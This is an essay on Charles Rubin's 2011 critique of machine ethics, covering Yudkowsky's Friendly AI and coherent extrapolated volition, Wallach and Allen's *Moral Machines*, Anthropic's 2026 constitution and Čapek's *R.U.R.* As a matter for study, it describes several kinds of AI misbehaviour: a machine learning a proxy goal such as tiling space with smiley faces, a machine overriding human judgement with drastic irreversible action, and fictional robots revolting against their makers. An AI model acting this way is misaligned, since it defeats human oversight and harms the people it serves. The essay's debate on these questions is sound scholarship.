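# Charles Rubin's critique of machine ethics in "Machine Morality and Human Responsibility" (2011)

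## The essay and the research it criticised

Near the start of his essay *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (2011), the American political theorist Charles T. Rubin asked whether any good can come from making robots more responsible so that people can be less responsible. The essay deals with machine ethics (also called machine morality), which is research aimed at building machines that take moral considerations into account when they act. Rubin examined two proposals, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI" programme and the approach in Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2008). He found both inadequate, and he thought that Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" in 1921, showed the danger more clearly.

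Rubin was then an associate professor of political science at Duquesne University, according to a notice on Big Think, and his Hudson Institute biography now lists him as professor emeritus. He wrote about environmentalism in *The Green Crusade* (1994) before turning to nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and the people who hope to use them to redesign humanity, which he later covered in *Eclipse of Man* (2014).

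Rubin wrote the essay for the second conference in the "Stuck with Virtue" series. The conference took place in April 2011 at Berry College in Rome, Georgia, and the University of Chicago's New Science of Virtues project sponsored it, according to *The New Atlantis*'s page for the symposium *Science, Virtue, and the Future of Humanity*. Ronald Bailey, Patrick J. Deneen and Robert P. Kraynak gave the other main papers, and Adam Keiper responded to Rubin. *The New Atlantis*, a journal of technology and society, printed Rubin's paper in issue 32 (Summer 2011, pages 58–79). Keiper and his colleague Ari N. Schulman wrote the printed response. According to the journal, both pieces later went into a book with the same title as the symposium.

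The organisers, Peter Augustine Lawler and Marc D. Guerra, argue in their introduction to the symposium that human beings will always need virtue, whatever technology does for them. Rubin's remark that an age of robots will leave us "stuck with morality" plays on the conference's name. His essay is a work of political philosophy that judges the engineers' proposals by what they assume about people. It offers no experiment or design.

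### Machine ethics in 2011

Allen, Wallach and Smit's *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), an early statement of the field's aims, opens with a runaway trolley that will kill five workers if it stays on its track and one if the driver steers it down a branch line. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the case in 1967 as a problem about human choices. By 2006 computers were driving trains at airports and on parts of the London, Paris and Copenhagen metros, and Allen, Wallach and Smit reasoned that a computer becomes more likely to face something like Foot's case as a rail network grows more complex. They asked whether a system that had information that five railway workers were on one track and a child was on the other should use it in its decision. The trains of the day, which they called "ethically oblivious", could not take such information into account.

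Dilemmas of this sort are rare, and the case for the field rests more on how large systems are built. Hundreds of people contribute to such a system, different companies build its parts, and there may be nobody who fully understands how the whole will respond to a new situation. Designers cannot specify the right response to circumstances they have not foreseen. Allen and colleagues concluded that, to limit harm in such circumstances, a system must itself be able to recognise possible harm and choose accordingly. They gave an example from Allen's life. He drove from Texas to California without using one of his credit cards, then tried to buy fuel with it near the Pacific coast. The card company's computer classed the purchase as suspicious, because it was almost 2,000 miles from his home and no trail of purchases led there, and automatically flagged his account and refused the card. The moral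 stakes in that case were low, but Allen and colleagues asked how people would feel about an automated medical system that refused someone a life-saving operation.

*Moral Machines* gives an example with higher stakes, the American power blackout of 2003. According to a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of the book, software agents and control systems at power plants began shutdown procedures, leaving almost no time for human intervention. The reasoning is that if people cannot step in quickly enough to supply judgement, the machine must already have some.

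The reviewer doubted that these cases all support the same conclusion. Wallach and Allen use "(ro)bots" for both physical robots and software agents, and the reviewer objected that this makes data-mining programs seem to pose an urgent problem, when only systems like the power grid do. A company that collects personal data has plenty of time to put a person in charge. Some dilemmas also have mechanical solutions. A lift is a kind of driverless train, and its enclosed shaft prevents trolley problems without any moral faculty. The objection seems fair. The blackout shows that automated systems can act faster than people can stop them, but the remedy might be a machine with less freedom to act. Allen and colleagues allowed for this, writing that if there turn out to be clear limits to building or managing moral machines, attention should shift toward more human intervention.

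Wallach and Allen used the term "artificial moral agent" for a machine that can recognise what matters morally in a situation and adjust its actions accordingly. They wanted such a machine to have functional morality, which Wallach's magazine editorial *The Conscience of the Machine* (2009) contrasts with operational morality. A machine is operationally moral when its designers can predict every situation it will meet and build in suitable behaviour. When they cannot, the machine needs functional morality, which is the ability to process moral considerations for itself when choosing what to do. Functional morality requires neither self-reflection nor free will.

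Full moral agency requires much more. A full moral agent understands right and wrong, chooses between them and bears responsibility for the choice. Philosophy Now's review of *Moral Machines* lists the requirements as consciousness, understanding and free will. Wallach and Allen did not expect machines to have any of these soon, but they thought the engineering could go ahead without them. Wallach (2010) read out a comparison with chess computers when he presented the book to a colloquium on the law of "futuristic persons". Chess computers can win tournaments, although nobody gives them credit for it. Similarly, a person can deny that a machine could ever deserve punishment and still want it to have "some facsimile of moral decision making".

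Wallach's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009) explains the two main ideas about how to produce such a facsimile. In a top-down approach, engineers program the machine with a moral theory or a set of rules, such as the Ten Commandments or utilitarianism, which tells an agent to bring about the greatest good for the greatest number. In a bottom-up approach, they write no explicit moral rules. The machine either tries out courses of action and learns from rewards for the praiseworthy ones, somewhat as a child does, or acquires its dispositions through simulated evolution. Wallach acknowledged that a utilitarian machine would need enormous knowledge of the world and of human psychology before it could add up the effects of an act, and that the learning algorithms of 2009 fell far short of what very young children can do. He expected that designers would have to combine the approaches and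 add something like emotional and social intelligence.

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a book-length design document, concerns a "human-equivalent or transhuman mind" whose own motives would lead it to benefit people and not harm them. Friendly AI began from the worry that such a mind might destroy humanity if its motives went wrong. Wallach and Allen were thinking instead of metro trains, power grids, bank software and robots that look after the elderly. They discussed the "Singularity", the predicted moment at which machine intelligence suddenly overtakes human intelligence, in only one section of their last chapter, and Allen wrote in *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011) that he was sceptical it would come.

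Rubin had some reason to treat the two programmes together, since Wallach listed "Friendly AI" among the names of the field. He had less reason to say that today's writers are interested in "truly sentient" AI. That description fits Yudkowsky's subject far better than it fits functional morality, which does not require sentience. Allen and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether a computer could have a mind, but thought work on acceptable behaviour could go ahead regardless.

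### How Rubin's argument runs

Rubin first assesses the proposals on their own terms. To act well, a machine needs some account of which acts are good, and he finds that Yudkowsky, like Wallach and Allen, is reluctant to give one and relies on the machine to learn. If it learns from ordinary people, it will pick up their confusions and disagreements and decide no better than they do, but with much more power. If it somehow surpasses its teachers, some of its decisions will look wrong to them, and they will have no sure way to tell superior judgement from failure. Rubin concludes that the proposals probably do not offer a viable way even to begin framing the problem.

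Rubin then spends the longest part of the essay on Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers kill all but one human. By his count, the characters hold as many as five ideas of what a moral robot would be, arising from different motives that include profit and the wish to free humanity from toil. Rubin thinks nobody can see the full range of moral problems in such machines without understanding why people want them, a question he believes Čapek took up and the researchers of 2011 did not.

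The essay ends with the responsibility argument, which holds that success would itself do harm because people who rely on moral machines become less responsible and more dependent. Rubin describes the moral machine as "a safe slave", which does what people want done and would rather not do themselves. He argues that the better it works, the more people will depend on it and so become subject to it. He grants that people already depend heavily on machines, but his car does not make travel decisions for him, and the power station does not decide how much electricity he should use or what for. He argues that a machine that makes such decisions changes the character of the dependence.

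This closing argument assumes that somebody could build a moral machine that works, which the opening argument doubts. The two are consistent because they deal with alternative outcomes. Lawler and Guerra read the essay this way when they wrote that the flight from responsibility will probably do people serious harm "whether the effort to mechanize virtue succeeds or fails". A reader can also accept one argument and reject the other. If an engineer overcame every difficulty that Rubin finds in moral learning, the responsibility argument would become more pressing, because people would then have good reason to hand over their decisions.

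Rubin overstates slightly when he says that today's authors overlooked his question about responsibility, which he calls the most obvious one. In 2006 Allen and colleagues had asked whether people would want to make sure that artificial moral agents did not undermine beliefs about human character and moral responsibility. They also said they were confident that relying on autonomous systems would not "undermine our basic humanity", because humans have always adapted to their technological products. But they gave the issue only a few sentences, and past adaptation to tools is weak evidence about machines that take over moral judgement, which is the case Rubin cares about.

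Rubin complains that the proposals have "not yet shown" how machines would reason better about morals than people do. He does not try to prove that moral agency cannot be engineered. When he calls AI "perhaps an impossible dream", he means truly sentient AI, and he goes straight on to consider what follows if it is possible. Keiper and Schulman make a stronger claim in their response to the essay. Introducing both pieces on The New Atlantis' blog Futurisms, Schulman ascribed to the response, and not to Rubin, the argument that a sentient and autonomous being with a guarantee of friendly behaviour is a "technical impossibility". Even that claim depends on the guarantee, and would leave room for a machine that usually behaves well.

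Rubin also hedges his forecast. He writes that the pursuit of moral machines "does not have to end this badly", referring to the catastrophe in Čapek's play, and that such an ending may not even be the most likely one. Practical wisdom, natural right, Providence or the constraints of human nature might protect people from the worst, but he says no one should count on it.

### Jonas and the grounds of ethics

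Before he discusses either proposal, Rubin quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas on why ethics is so hard in a scientific age. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1973), Jonas argued that people needed a new ethics because modern technology let them affect the whole planet and the make-up of future human beings. Earlier ethics took the human condition as fixed and had no rules for acts on that scale. But the science behind this power had also "neutralized" nature, and then man himself, with respect to value, which eroded the basis for deriving norms. Jonas allowed that people still had a feeling for right and wrong, but said they lost confidence in it when their knowledge did not support it. The search for an ethical theory therefore looked like "a fool's errand", even though people urgently needed one.

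Rubin sees machine ethics as an example of this. He finds it ironic that researchers in robotics and AI, which are at the leading edge of science, have at last discovered the importance of ethics, but he is not surprised that they don't yet see it clearly.

Rubin stops quoting Jonas one sentence early. Jonas continued, "Yet we have no choice in the matter but to try." He reasoned that people act in any case and will have some ethic or other, which may be a wrong one by default if they don't try to find the right one. Wallach and Allen could have said much the same about software that was already refusing credit cards and shutting down power plants. Two other parts of Jonas's lecture support Rubin better. In one, Jonas counselled restraint because the human power to act had outgrown the power to foresee and to judge. In the other, which Rubin does not quote, Jonas discussed controlling behaviour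 with drugs and electrodes. He held that each time an impersonal mechanism replaces the human way of dealing with human problems, people move further along "the road from responsible subjects to programmed behavior systems", an idea closely related to Rubin's responsibility argument.

The erosion of norms only partly explains the trouble in machine ethics. The researchers had no agreed morality to program, but Allen and colleagues pointed out that theologians and philosophers had been arguing for centuries about which values should direct human conduct, and modern science can hardly be to blame for all of that. Jonas's diagnosis better explains why technically minded people hesitate to defend any moral answer as true. Rubin sees this hesitation in Yudkowsky, who put "Isn't all morality relative?" among the first questions in his own FAQ. Yudkowsky sought a secure basis in the one judgement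 he expected everyone to share, that an AI should not destroy humanity.

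## Yudkowsky's Friendly AI: can programmers teach a machine to be good?

Rubin points out that agreeing an AI should not destroy humanity gives it little help with everyday decisions. Yudkowsky's working standard, which he called volition-based Friendliness, went further and mostly left individuals to decide what is good for them. The AI should not cause involuntary pain, death or alteration, should try to do something about these when it sees them happening, and should try to fulfil people's requests. Each person would decide whether life is better than death for them. Rubin notices the influence of John Stuart Mill, who held that society may interfere with a person only to prevent harm to others. He seems right about the influence, but Yudkowsky called such rules interim results in his FAQ and put most of his effort into how an AI would learn.

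### How the machine would learn

Yudkowsky divided the work into three problems. Friendliness content is what the AI decides in a particular case, acquisition is how it learns to decide that way, and structure is what makes it want to learn. He thought people argue almost entirely about content, which he called "the icing on the cake". In his view, the mental processes people use when they argue about morality would be much harder to reproduce, and nobody notices them because everyone has them. He also assumed that programmers would get some of the content wrong. A machine with a fixed list of rules would keep their mistakes, so he wanted one that could find and repair them.

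For this to work, the AI has to treat what its programmers tell it as evidence about Friendliness, which they may have described badly. Yudkowsky's example is a typing error. A programmer types "You have been Fierndly", then corrects the word and explains that she hit a wrong key. An AI clever enough to follow the explanation learns that the message began as an intention in her mind and that she made a mistake in typing it. Later she corrects a mistake in her own thinking, and the AI learns that her intentions can be wrong too.

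The AI also asks its programmers about hypothetical scenarios and real decisions, and why they answer as they do. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents but disagree about which side is safer. An AI that learned only which side each faction prefers would have to join one of them, but an AI that knew both wanted fewer accidents could look at the accident figures.

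Yudkowsky wanted the AI to base its morality on the mental equipment that nearly all humans share and to discard whatever came from its programmers' personalities. If one could combine everyone's preferences, he argued, selfish wishes would mostly cancel out because each person favours someone different, while altruistic wishes would add up. The adult AI would be at least as philosophically sophisticated as any human who ever lived (he named Martin Luther King) and would give its programmers' morality no extra weight.

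A Friendly AI would not need human friendship instincts. Yudkowsky defined Friendliness by outward behaviour. He also thought that evolved traits such as selfishness and resentment would not appear in a machine by themselves.

### Who says which behaviour is friendly?

Rubin's first objection starts from that definition. Engineers can make a robot smile by a process unrelated to what makes a person smile, and Rubin thinks Yudkowsky treats friendliness the same way. But if only the behaviour counts, someone must say which behaviour is friendly. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid defining this Friendliness content, and Rubin concludes that the learning approach is left "adrift".

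However, a system can learn a category from judged examples without anyone defining it. Yudkowsky observed that people easily tell a computer mouse from a keyboard, although someone determined to argue could stretch a description of one to fit the other. Image-recognition programs learn such distinctions from labelled pictures. A machine might learn to recognise friendly acts in a similar way, so the lack of a definition doesn't rule out the approach. But each label is a moral judgement, so Rubin is right that somebody has to supply Friendliness content, in this case by labelling the examples.

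Rubin is less fair in suggesting that Yudkowsky hoped to escape it. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that an excellent architecture might in theory produce a Friendly AI without any formal theory of content, but leaves out what Yudkowsky wrote shortly afterwards: "In practice, this will never happen". Yudkowsky explained that no competent programmer could work out the architecture without strong and specific ideas about content.

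Learning from examples has a worse problem, which Yudkowsky (2004) illustrated in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. An AI trained to make humans smile may acquire a goal that it can satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. While the AI is weak, that goal might lead to the same behaviour as a real concern for people's happiness, so the judges could label every example correctly and still not know what the AI had learned. Rubin's smiling robot would have been a good example of this problem, but he used it to make the weaker point about definitions.

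Even in 2001, Yudkowsky thought motives were important. He wrote that internal behaviours matter as much as external actions because they produce the results, and that if an AI stops wanting to be Friendly, "you've already lost". He hoped to make its motives partly human, leaving out resentment and selfishness but reproducing whatever in people gives rise to their good wishes.

### Whose morality does it learn?

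Programmers are no more likely than anyone else to have taken a course in ethics, and Rubin doubts that a course would help. He adds that computer scientists commonly disdain the humanities, the study of what it is to be human. If the programmers picked up their morality from society, their judgements will be about as good as everyone else's. A broader team would bring in "diverse perspectives", but also the disagreements that made the problem hard. Rubin asks whether "no more unreliable a friend than a human being" is a high enough standard for a machine with so much power over people's lives.

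Rubin does not discuss Yudkowsky's plan to filter out the programmers' personalities, which was meant to deal with this problem. The plan works best when one side is plainly selfish. In Yudkowsky's example, a boy wants a whole candy bar and a girl proposes that they split it equally. Giving him three-quarters would not be a fair compromise, because his only reason for claiming more than half is that he wants it. But in many moral disagreements, everyone means well. Yudkowsky himself asked whether a doctor is unfriendly if he gives a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who has asked to die. Someone who says yes and someone who says no may care equally about the patient, so adding up their altruism won't settle the matter. Yudkowsky suggested settling any remaining disagreements by majority vote, which produces a decision but gives the losing side no reason to think it right.

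Still, a machine that inherits human disagreements could do better than the people who taught it. The Dexters and the Sinisters disagree largely about facts, and a machine with better information could settle their dispute. It might also apply shared principles more evenly than people do when their own interests are at stake. Rubin's objection holds for the disagreements that would remain, but nobody knows how many there would be.

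### The dilemma of the morally superior machine

Rubin asks whether a decision that strikes nearly everyone as wrong would count against a machine's moral judgement or in its favour. On Yudkowsky's definition it should count against, because friendliness is whatever most people would consider friendly. But being nice to someone can differ from doing what is good for him, and the decision might be "tough love".

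This amounts to a dilemma. If human judgement is the standard, a machine that departs from it is mistaken, so no machine can be morally better than people. A machine could be better than people only under some other standard, and then people would have no way to check whether it was.

The claim that no machine could surpass a human standard is too hasty. An accountant who finds an error in a client's books relies on arithmetic that the client already accepts. People also fall short of their own moral principles through haste, bias or ignorance, and a machine that applied those principles more reliably would be better by their own standards. Rubin considers a similar possibility when he grants that disinterested calculation could free an AI from passion and interest. A machine that claims to have found better principles is a harder case.

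People can trust experts whose reasoning they can't follow if the experts have a good track record. A patient cannot assess a surgeon's technique but can find out whether earlier patients recovered, and both of them know what recovery is. Moral advice sometimes has results like that, as when a family follows advice it dislikes and is later glad. But if people disagree about what a good result is, they will also disagree about the machine's track record. Popularity is a poor substitute, because if people rated a machine's moral advice above a professional ethicist's, this would show that they found it persuasive or well written, which bad advice can also be.

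Experts can also explain themselves. Rubin objects that a person might need many lifetimes to work through the data and reasoning behind a decision that an advanced AI made in a moment. That would matter only if an explanation had to include every step. A doctor can justify an operation in a few minutes without teaching the patient medicine, and a machine could point to a harm that everyone had overlooked and let people check that it was real. Rubin then asks a better question, which is whether people who understood the computation would therefore understand the decision in their own moral terms, let alone agree with it. They probably would not, unless the explanation connected with something they already valued. A machine that reasoned better than people could also talk them into a mistake.

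The most promising test is whether people agree with the machine after reflection. Many people once thought slavery normal, and their descendants are appalled by it. Human judgement can therefore remain the standard even when present opinion is wrong, which makes the dilemma much less serious. But this kind of reflection took generations, and it would have to be reasonably independent of the machine, or people would only be learning to agree with it.

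Together, these tests might justify trusting a machine that gives advice or makes decisions people can reverse. They do much less to justify trusting one that takes drastic, irreversible action for reasons nobody can yet understand. Rubin suspects that people would defer to it anyway, as children do to an adult. Since they built the machine to get better decisions, they would have every incentive to blame their own ignorance when a decision seemed wrong.

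### What Yudkowsky changed in 2004

Rubin built his case on the 2001 text, but Yudkowsky had already faced much the same dilemma in his 2004 revision. There he proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He gave the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A doesn't really help him, since he would have chosen B if he had known. Yudkowsky called his proposal coherent extrapolated volition. It applies this reasoning to everyone's wishes and has the AI act where the improved wishes agree.

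Under the proposal, the standard is what people would agree to after reflection, but the AI has to predict that agreement before the reflection happens. This could allow a machine to be wiser than present opinion while still being bound by human judgement. But people would have to trust its forecast of what they would think if they were better informed and better people.

Yudkowsky gave up individual volition as the starting point because he feared it would permanently fix the programmers' rules about who counts as an individual and how individuals affect one another. A six-month-old baby does not wish to become an adult, so an AI that served only the baby's own volition might turn it into something no parent would recognise. He also argued that starting with a collective process would allow a later choice of individualism, while starting with individualism could never be undone. He had once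 been a libertarian who ruled out "even the smallest nonconsensual touch", but he was no longer sure of that position. Rubin's remark about Mill therefore describes a view Yudkowsky had already abandoned.

Yudkowsky agreed with Rubin about the programmers' qualifications. He called them "ordinary shmucks" who did not deserve a larger vote than anybody else, and he ridiculed people who wanted to give an AI their own Four Great Moral Principles without asking what would happen if those principles were wrong. He also admitted that humanity's extrapolated wishes might not agree on anything, or that a selfish 80 per cent might outvote the other 20.

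Yudkowsky's answers to the problem of checking the machine were tentative. He first suggested that humanity's wiser future selves should find it easier to forbid something than to command it. If they were likely to value cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody today could understand, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. This is a sensible way to limit the damage from a mistaken forecast. But in the same essay he had second thoughts, because such rules might make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first design.

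He also considered a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he saw that the judge's horror might be misleading. An American abolitionist of 1800 who saw the year 2000 would be glad that slavery had ended, but might be horrified by interracial marriage. This is another form of Rubin's question about refutation and vindication, and Yudkowsky left it open. His general rule was to trust nothing until it visibly worked better than the people checking it, and he hoped that later theory would explain how to verify this. He guessed that an AI which displayed its reasoning to humanity would do harm, because people should invent their own philosophies, but without that display ordinary people couldn't use the AI's explanations to check it.

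Yudkowsky later disowned the earlier work. In 2004 he wrote that his younger self had not come close to getting the theory right, although he could see the foundations of the new model in it. On his website he tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and adds, "I do not share his opinions." His reasons were mostly different from Rubin's. In a later essay, *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he blamed himself for wanting to start programming as soon as there was money, instead of admitting that he did not know how to do it.

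Rubin's choice of text was still understandable. The Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, linked to the document in its FAQ. In a forum discussion titled *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, a reader who had found the link asked whether the document was worth reading, since it seemed to be ten years old. One reply called it largely obsolete, and another said that some people at the institute thought it made important points found nowhere else.

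### Would a guarantee require solving ethics?

Keiper and Schulman's *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* (2011) appears to be the only direct published reply to Rubin's essay. They largely side with him and go further. They argue that to guarantee robots acted ethically, people would need to know and broadly agree on the best ethical system, and so would first have to "solve all of ethics". They note that Yudkowsky's definition of friendliness closely resembles the first two of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them. The main difference is that Yudkowsky wants the robot to follow the rules willingly.

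Keiper and Schulman's main example is a robot babysitter. A child asks for ice cream. Because he wants it and eating it causes no involuntary pain or death, the robot should apparently say yes. But the robot knows that fat and sugar carry risks, which suggests no, and that too little fat is also dangerous for a child. The answer may depend on whether he has had dinner, or whether he is terribly sad and nothing else will cheer him up. If he starts eating without permission, the robot must decide whether to stop him and how much force to use. Keiper and Schulman conclude that the robot would have to settle questions in medicine, child psychology, parenting and law before it could be sure of doing the right thing.

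Nobody thinks a human babysitter needs a theory of everything to settle these questions before she can do her job. She follows the parents' instructions, and allows a small bowl of ice cream or phones to ask. A robot could do the same. Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004 that a young AI should call a programmer or shut down, rather than guess, when its picture of what people want became too chaotic. The ice cream example shows how much a guarantee would require, but Yudkowsky had not offered one. He had already written in 2001 that the risk "cannot be eliminated", and he compared a Friendly AI's chance of failure with that of a human mind given the same power.

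Their other case is harder to answer. A man is about to shoot someone, and an armed robot can stop him only by shooting him first, with no time to ask anybody. The robot breaks Yudkowsky's rule whether or not it acts, and the right choice may change if the gunman is a police officer or the intended victim is a threat to others. Neither listing bad outcomes nor predicting them better establishes which is worse, so someone has to rank them beforehand or leave the choice to the machine. Police officers face such choices without having solved ethics, but other people can hold them to account afterwards.

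Keiper and Schulman also argue that a being without longings very similar to ours "cannot be our friend". They draw on Jonas, who held that only living things have needs, and that hunger, fear and love turn objects into goals. They think a machine without longings, however rational, could not understand a child's wish for ice cream or an adult's wish for liberty. This is plausible as a claim about friendship, since friends usually share something of each other's lives. But "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's technical term for an AI that benefits people, and a machine might do that without being anyone's friend. A better question is whether it could do so without understanding human longings. Yudkowsky's position was closer to theirs than they acknowledged. He had complained in 2004 that people who wanted to give an AI ten commandments would pass on moral statements without the human emotions that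 make sense of them.

### Who teaches the machine now?

AI companies have since begun to publish the values they try to teach their models, so outsiders can see who some of the teachers are. On 21 January 2026 Anthropic released a new version of its document, *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour it intends its Claude models to have. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that the document plays a crucial role in training. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith were the lead authors, and the author list includes "several Claude models".

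Rubin had charitably wondered whether "programmer" might mean a team that looked outside its own profession for people skilled in moral judgement. Anthropic did consult outsiders. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that two of the fifteen external reviewers named in the document are Catholic clergy, one a pastor in California with a master's degree in computer science and the other an Irish bishop with a background in moral theology. This answers Rubin's complaint that the teachers would know nothing about ethics. It does less to address moral disagreement, because Catholic moral theology is itself disputed and a private company still decides which advice to take.

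Anthropic previously gave its models a simpler list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. According to Fortune (2026), the company now tries to teach the model why it should act in certain ways, so that it can apply broad principles in new situations. Yudkowsky's AI was supposed to ask for its programmers' reasons for the same purpose. The technology site The Decoder reports that Anthropic also uses the constitution, a written statement of values, to create artificial training examples. Rubin had pictured programmers answering questions one at a time.

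The new approach leaves more to the model's judgement, and Rubin's third objection applies to it on a small scale. When Claude gives an unexpected answer in a case the authors did not foresee, it may have understood their reasons better than they did, or it may have misunderstood them. Anthropic's staff can ask it to explain the answer, compare the answer with its behaviour in similar cases, and think it over. They can also correct the model in later training, which would not be possible with the all-powerful machine Rubin had in mind.

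## Čapek's R.U.R. and the argument that moral machines make people less responsible

Rubin turned to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921) to ask why anyone wants a moral machine. In the play, a company called Rossum's Universal Robots makes artificial workers on a remote island. The robots are made of living tissue and look human. Helena Glory arrives from the League of Humanity, hoping to free them, and marries the company's director, Harry Domin. Ten years later, robots do the world's work and fight its wars, and women have stopped having children. The robots revolt and kill everyone except Alquist, the head of construction. Helena has by then burned the instructions for making robots, so the robots will die out too.

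### Five ideas of a good robot

The company's idea of a good robot is a servant that obeys without complaint and wants nothing in return. Old Rossum, a scientist, had spent ten years trying to copy a human being exactly, to prove that God was unnecessary. His younger relative, an engineer, thought human beings were too complicated and left out whatever did not help with work, such as feeling happy or playing the violin. He wanted a cheap worker, which meant one with few needs. These robots will also obey any order, including the kind that human soldiers sometimes refuse. Governments buy them as soldiers, and a newspaper reports that they have massacred more than 700,000 people on a commander's orders. Helena is shocked that people gave the order.

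Domin judges robots by what they will do for humanity. He expects them to produce so much that everything will be free, and people will then do only what they like and work at perfecting themselves. He hates poverty and wants nobody to "go stupid standing at somebody else's machines". Rubin sees contempt for ordinary human beings in this, because Domin hopes to turn them into an aristocracy or even something higher than human. That seems partly right, although a man can hate drudgery without despising people. Domin's certainty does more harm than any contempt. He said at the start that terrible things might happen along the way, so he treats them as a stage in the plan when they do. When he wrongly believes that the revolt has failed, he proposes to build a factory in every country and train each factory's robots to hate the robots from all the others, so that they can never unite again.

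Busman, the commercial director, thinks a good robot is one that sells. Robots cost so little to run that factories rush to buy them, and factories without them go bankrupt. During the final siege, Busman tells his colleagues that they never really controlled production. Orders came in from all over the world, and the company filled them while its managers talked about progress. Rubin treats this as an excuse, because if demand is irresistible, nobody has to answer for meeting it. It is an excuse, but it also helps explain why production never stopped, which Domin's dream alone does not.

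Helena wants robots to be the equals of humans. She both pities and fears them, and hopes that making them more like people would help them understand people better and hate them less. Dr Gall, the head of research, is in love with her and secretly alters a few hundred robots at her request. Helena has one of them, Radius, put to work in the library so that he can educate himself. He tells her, "I wish to be the master of people," and later leads the attack on the island. Busman works out that only about one robot in a million was altered, and his colleagues conclude that Gall is not to blame. Rubin calls this reasoning specious, and he is right, since a revolt needs few leaders.

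The last kind of good robot appears without anyone planning it. Gall models a robot on Helena and gives up on her as good for nothing. After the revolt, Alquist finds her with another robot, Primus, and tests them by announcing that he will dissect one of them. Each offers to die in the other's place. Alquist lets them go, calls them Adam and Eve, and takes their love as a sign from God that life will continue. Rubin points out that the ending is hopeful mainly for someone who shares Alquist's faith. The robots have no known way of having children, and humanity is finished in any case. Still, any hope comes from the robots' capacity for love, which has no use at work and is the kind of capacity the company's engineers had tried to leave out.

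### Why leaving out pain was a mistake

The engineers also fail to make a reliable servant. Occasionally a robot stops work, smashes whatever it is holding and grinds its teeth. The translation Rubin uses calls this "Robotic Palsy", and David Wyllie's calls it "robot cramp". Domin blames a production fault, while Helena thinks it shows that robots have souls. Robots also injure themselves, because their simplified nervous system leaves them with almost no sense of pain. They push their hands into machines, cut off fingers and smash their heads. Gall wants to give them pain as an automatic protection.

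Rubin can see why a manufacturer would leave out pain, since a worker who feels none will work harder and longer. But workers also need pain to know when to stop. Robots with neither pain nor a gauge for an overseer to read will work past their limits, and Rubin suggests that this overwork could cause the Palsy. The designers removed what looked like a weakness without asking what it does for people, so the company sold a defective product.

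This convincingly criticizes the design but explains the revolt less well. After Radius smashes some moulds, Gall pricks the robot's hand with a needle, and Radius winces sharply. Gall decides that the outburst was not robot cramp and may have been rage or defiance. So the robot who leads the attack can feel pain, and his complaint is that he has a master. Pain might protect him from injury, but it doesn't make him more willing to serve.

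The example also applies to Yudkowsky's hope of leaving resentment out of his AI while keeping the sources of human goodwill. Resentment helps people notice when someone is exploiting them, and a designer who omits it should know whether anything good depends on it. However, a machine can sometimes keep the function of a trait without the trait itself. A gauge of the kind Rubin mentions could warn an overseer that a robot was near its limit without causing the robot pain.

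### The responsibility argument

With robots surrounding the house, Alquist asks who is to blame, and the company's robot psychologist answers that nobody is. Rubin thinks Domin's project involved a flight from responsibility from the beginning. Domin took it on himself to change the human condition so that everyone else could be irresponsible. Rubin accuses Yudkowsky, Wallach and Allen of unwittingly repeating this contradiction. His argument runs roughly as follows:

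1. People build moral machines so that they can hand over decisions that they cannot make or would rather not make.
2. The better the machines work, the more decisions people will hand over.
3. Mastery over servants harms the masters' character, and the harm is greater when they are masters only in name.
4. Depending on a machine that decides differs from depending on a car or a power station, which leaves the decisions to people.
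5. Therefore, even if the machines work as intended and never revolt, people will become less responsible and end up subject to them.

Rubin supports the second premise by observing that once people see a machine take over one unwelcome task, they find it easier to imagine handing over the next, until they can hardly say what machines could not do better. He mentions Adam Smith's story of a boy who worked a valve on a fire engine, an early steam engine. The boy tied a string to the valve so that it opened and shut by itself, and went off to play.

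To support the conclusion, Rubin argues that the revolt only makes obvious a hierarchy that would have existed without it. He could have quoted Gall, who tells Helena that the public would lynch anyone who urged the company to stop making robots, and that it may already be too late to go back. People can no longer do without robots, even though nearly all the robots still obey. But the scene doesn't help with the fourth premise, because the robots at that point supply labour and do not decide how anyone should live. *R.U.R.* is mostly about people who hand over their work, and Rubin needs a further argument to extend the point to people who hand over their judgement.

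Rubin also compares the childlessness in the play with falling birth rates in technologically advanced societies. The comparison is weak because those rates began to fall long before anyone could leave moral decisions to a machine. His concession that the pursuit of moral machines "may not even be most likely to end this badly" seems to cover only the worst outcomes, such as extinction. He does not withdraw the claim that people would be subject even to machines that worked well.

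### What can a play establish?

Čapek decided what his robots would do, so their revolt is not evidence that real ones would behave the same way. Yudkowsky did not expect a machine to feel resentment unless someone built it in. The robots may also mainly represent people. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Prove You're Not a Robot*, a review of a new translation by Štěpán Šimek, discusses the temptation to use mechanical figures as metaphors for people. Čapek's robots form a union and address a manifesto to the robots of the world, which makes them sound like the workers of 1920. On that reading, the play is more a warning against treating people as equipment than a work about artificial minds.

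A play can still show how motives combine. Domin wants to end poverty, Busman wants to fill orders and Helena wants justice for the robots. Nobody at the company wants humanity to die, but each of these three makes the catastrophe more likely. When Helena says she only meant it for the best, Domin replies that they all did. Readers can judge whether such motives are familiar and could work against each other in this way. This is Rubin's best use of the play, and it gives engineers a good reason to ask who will buy a moral machine and what for.

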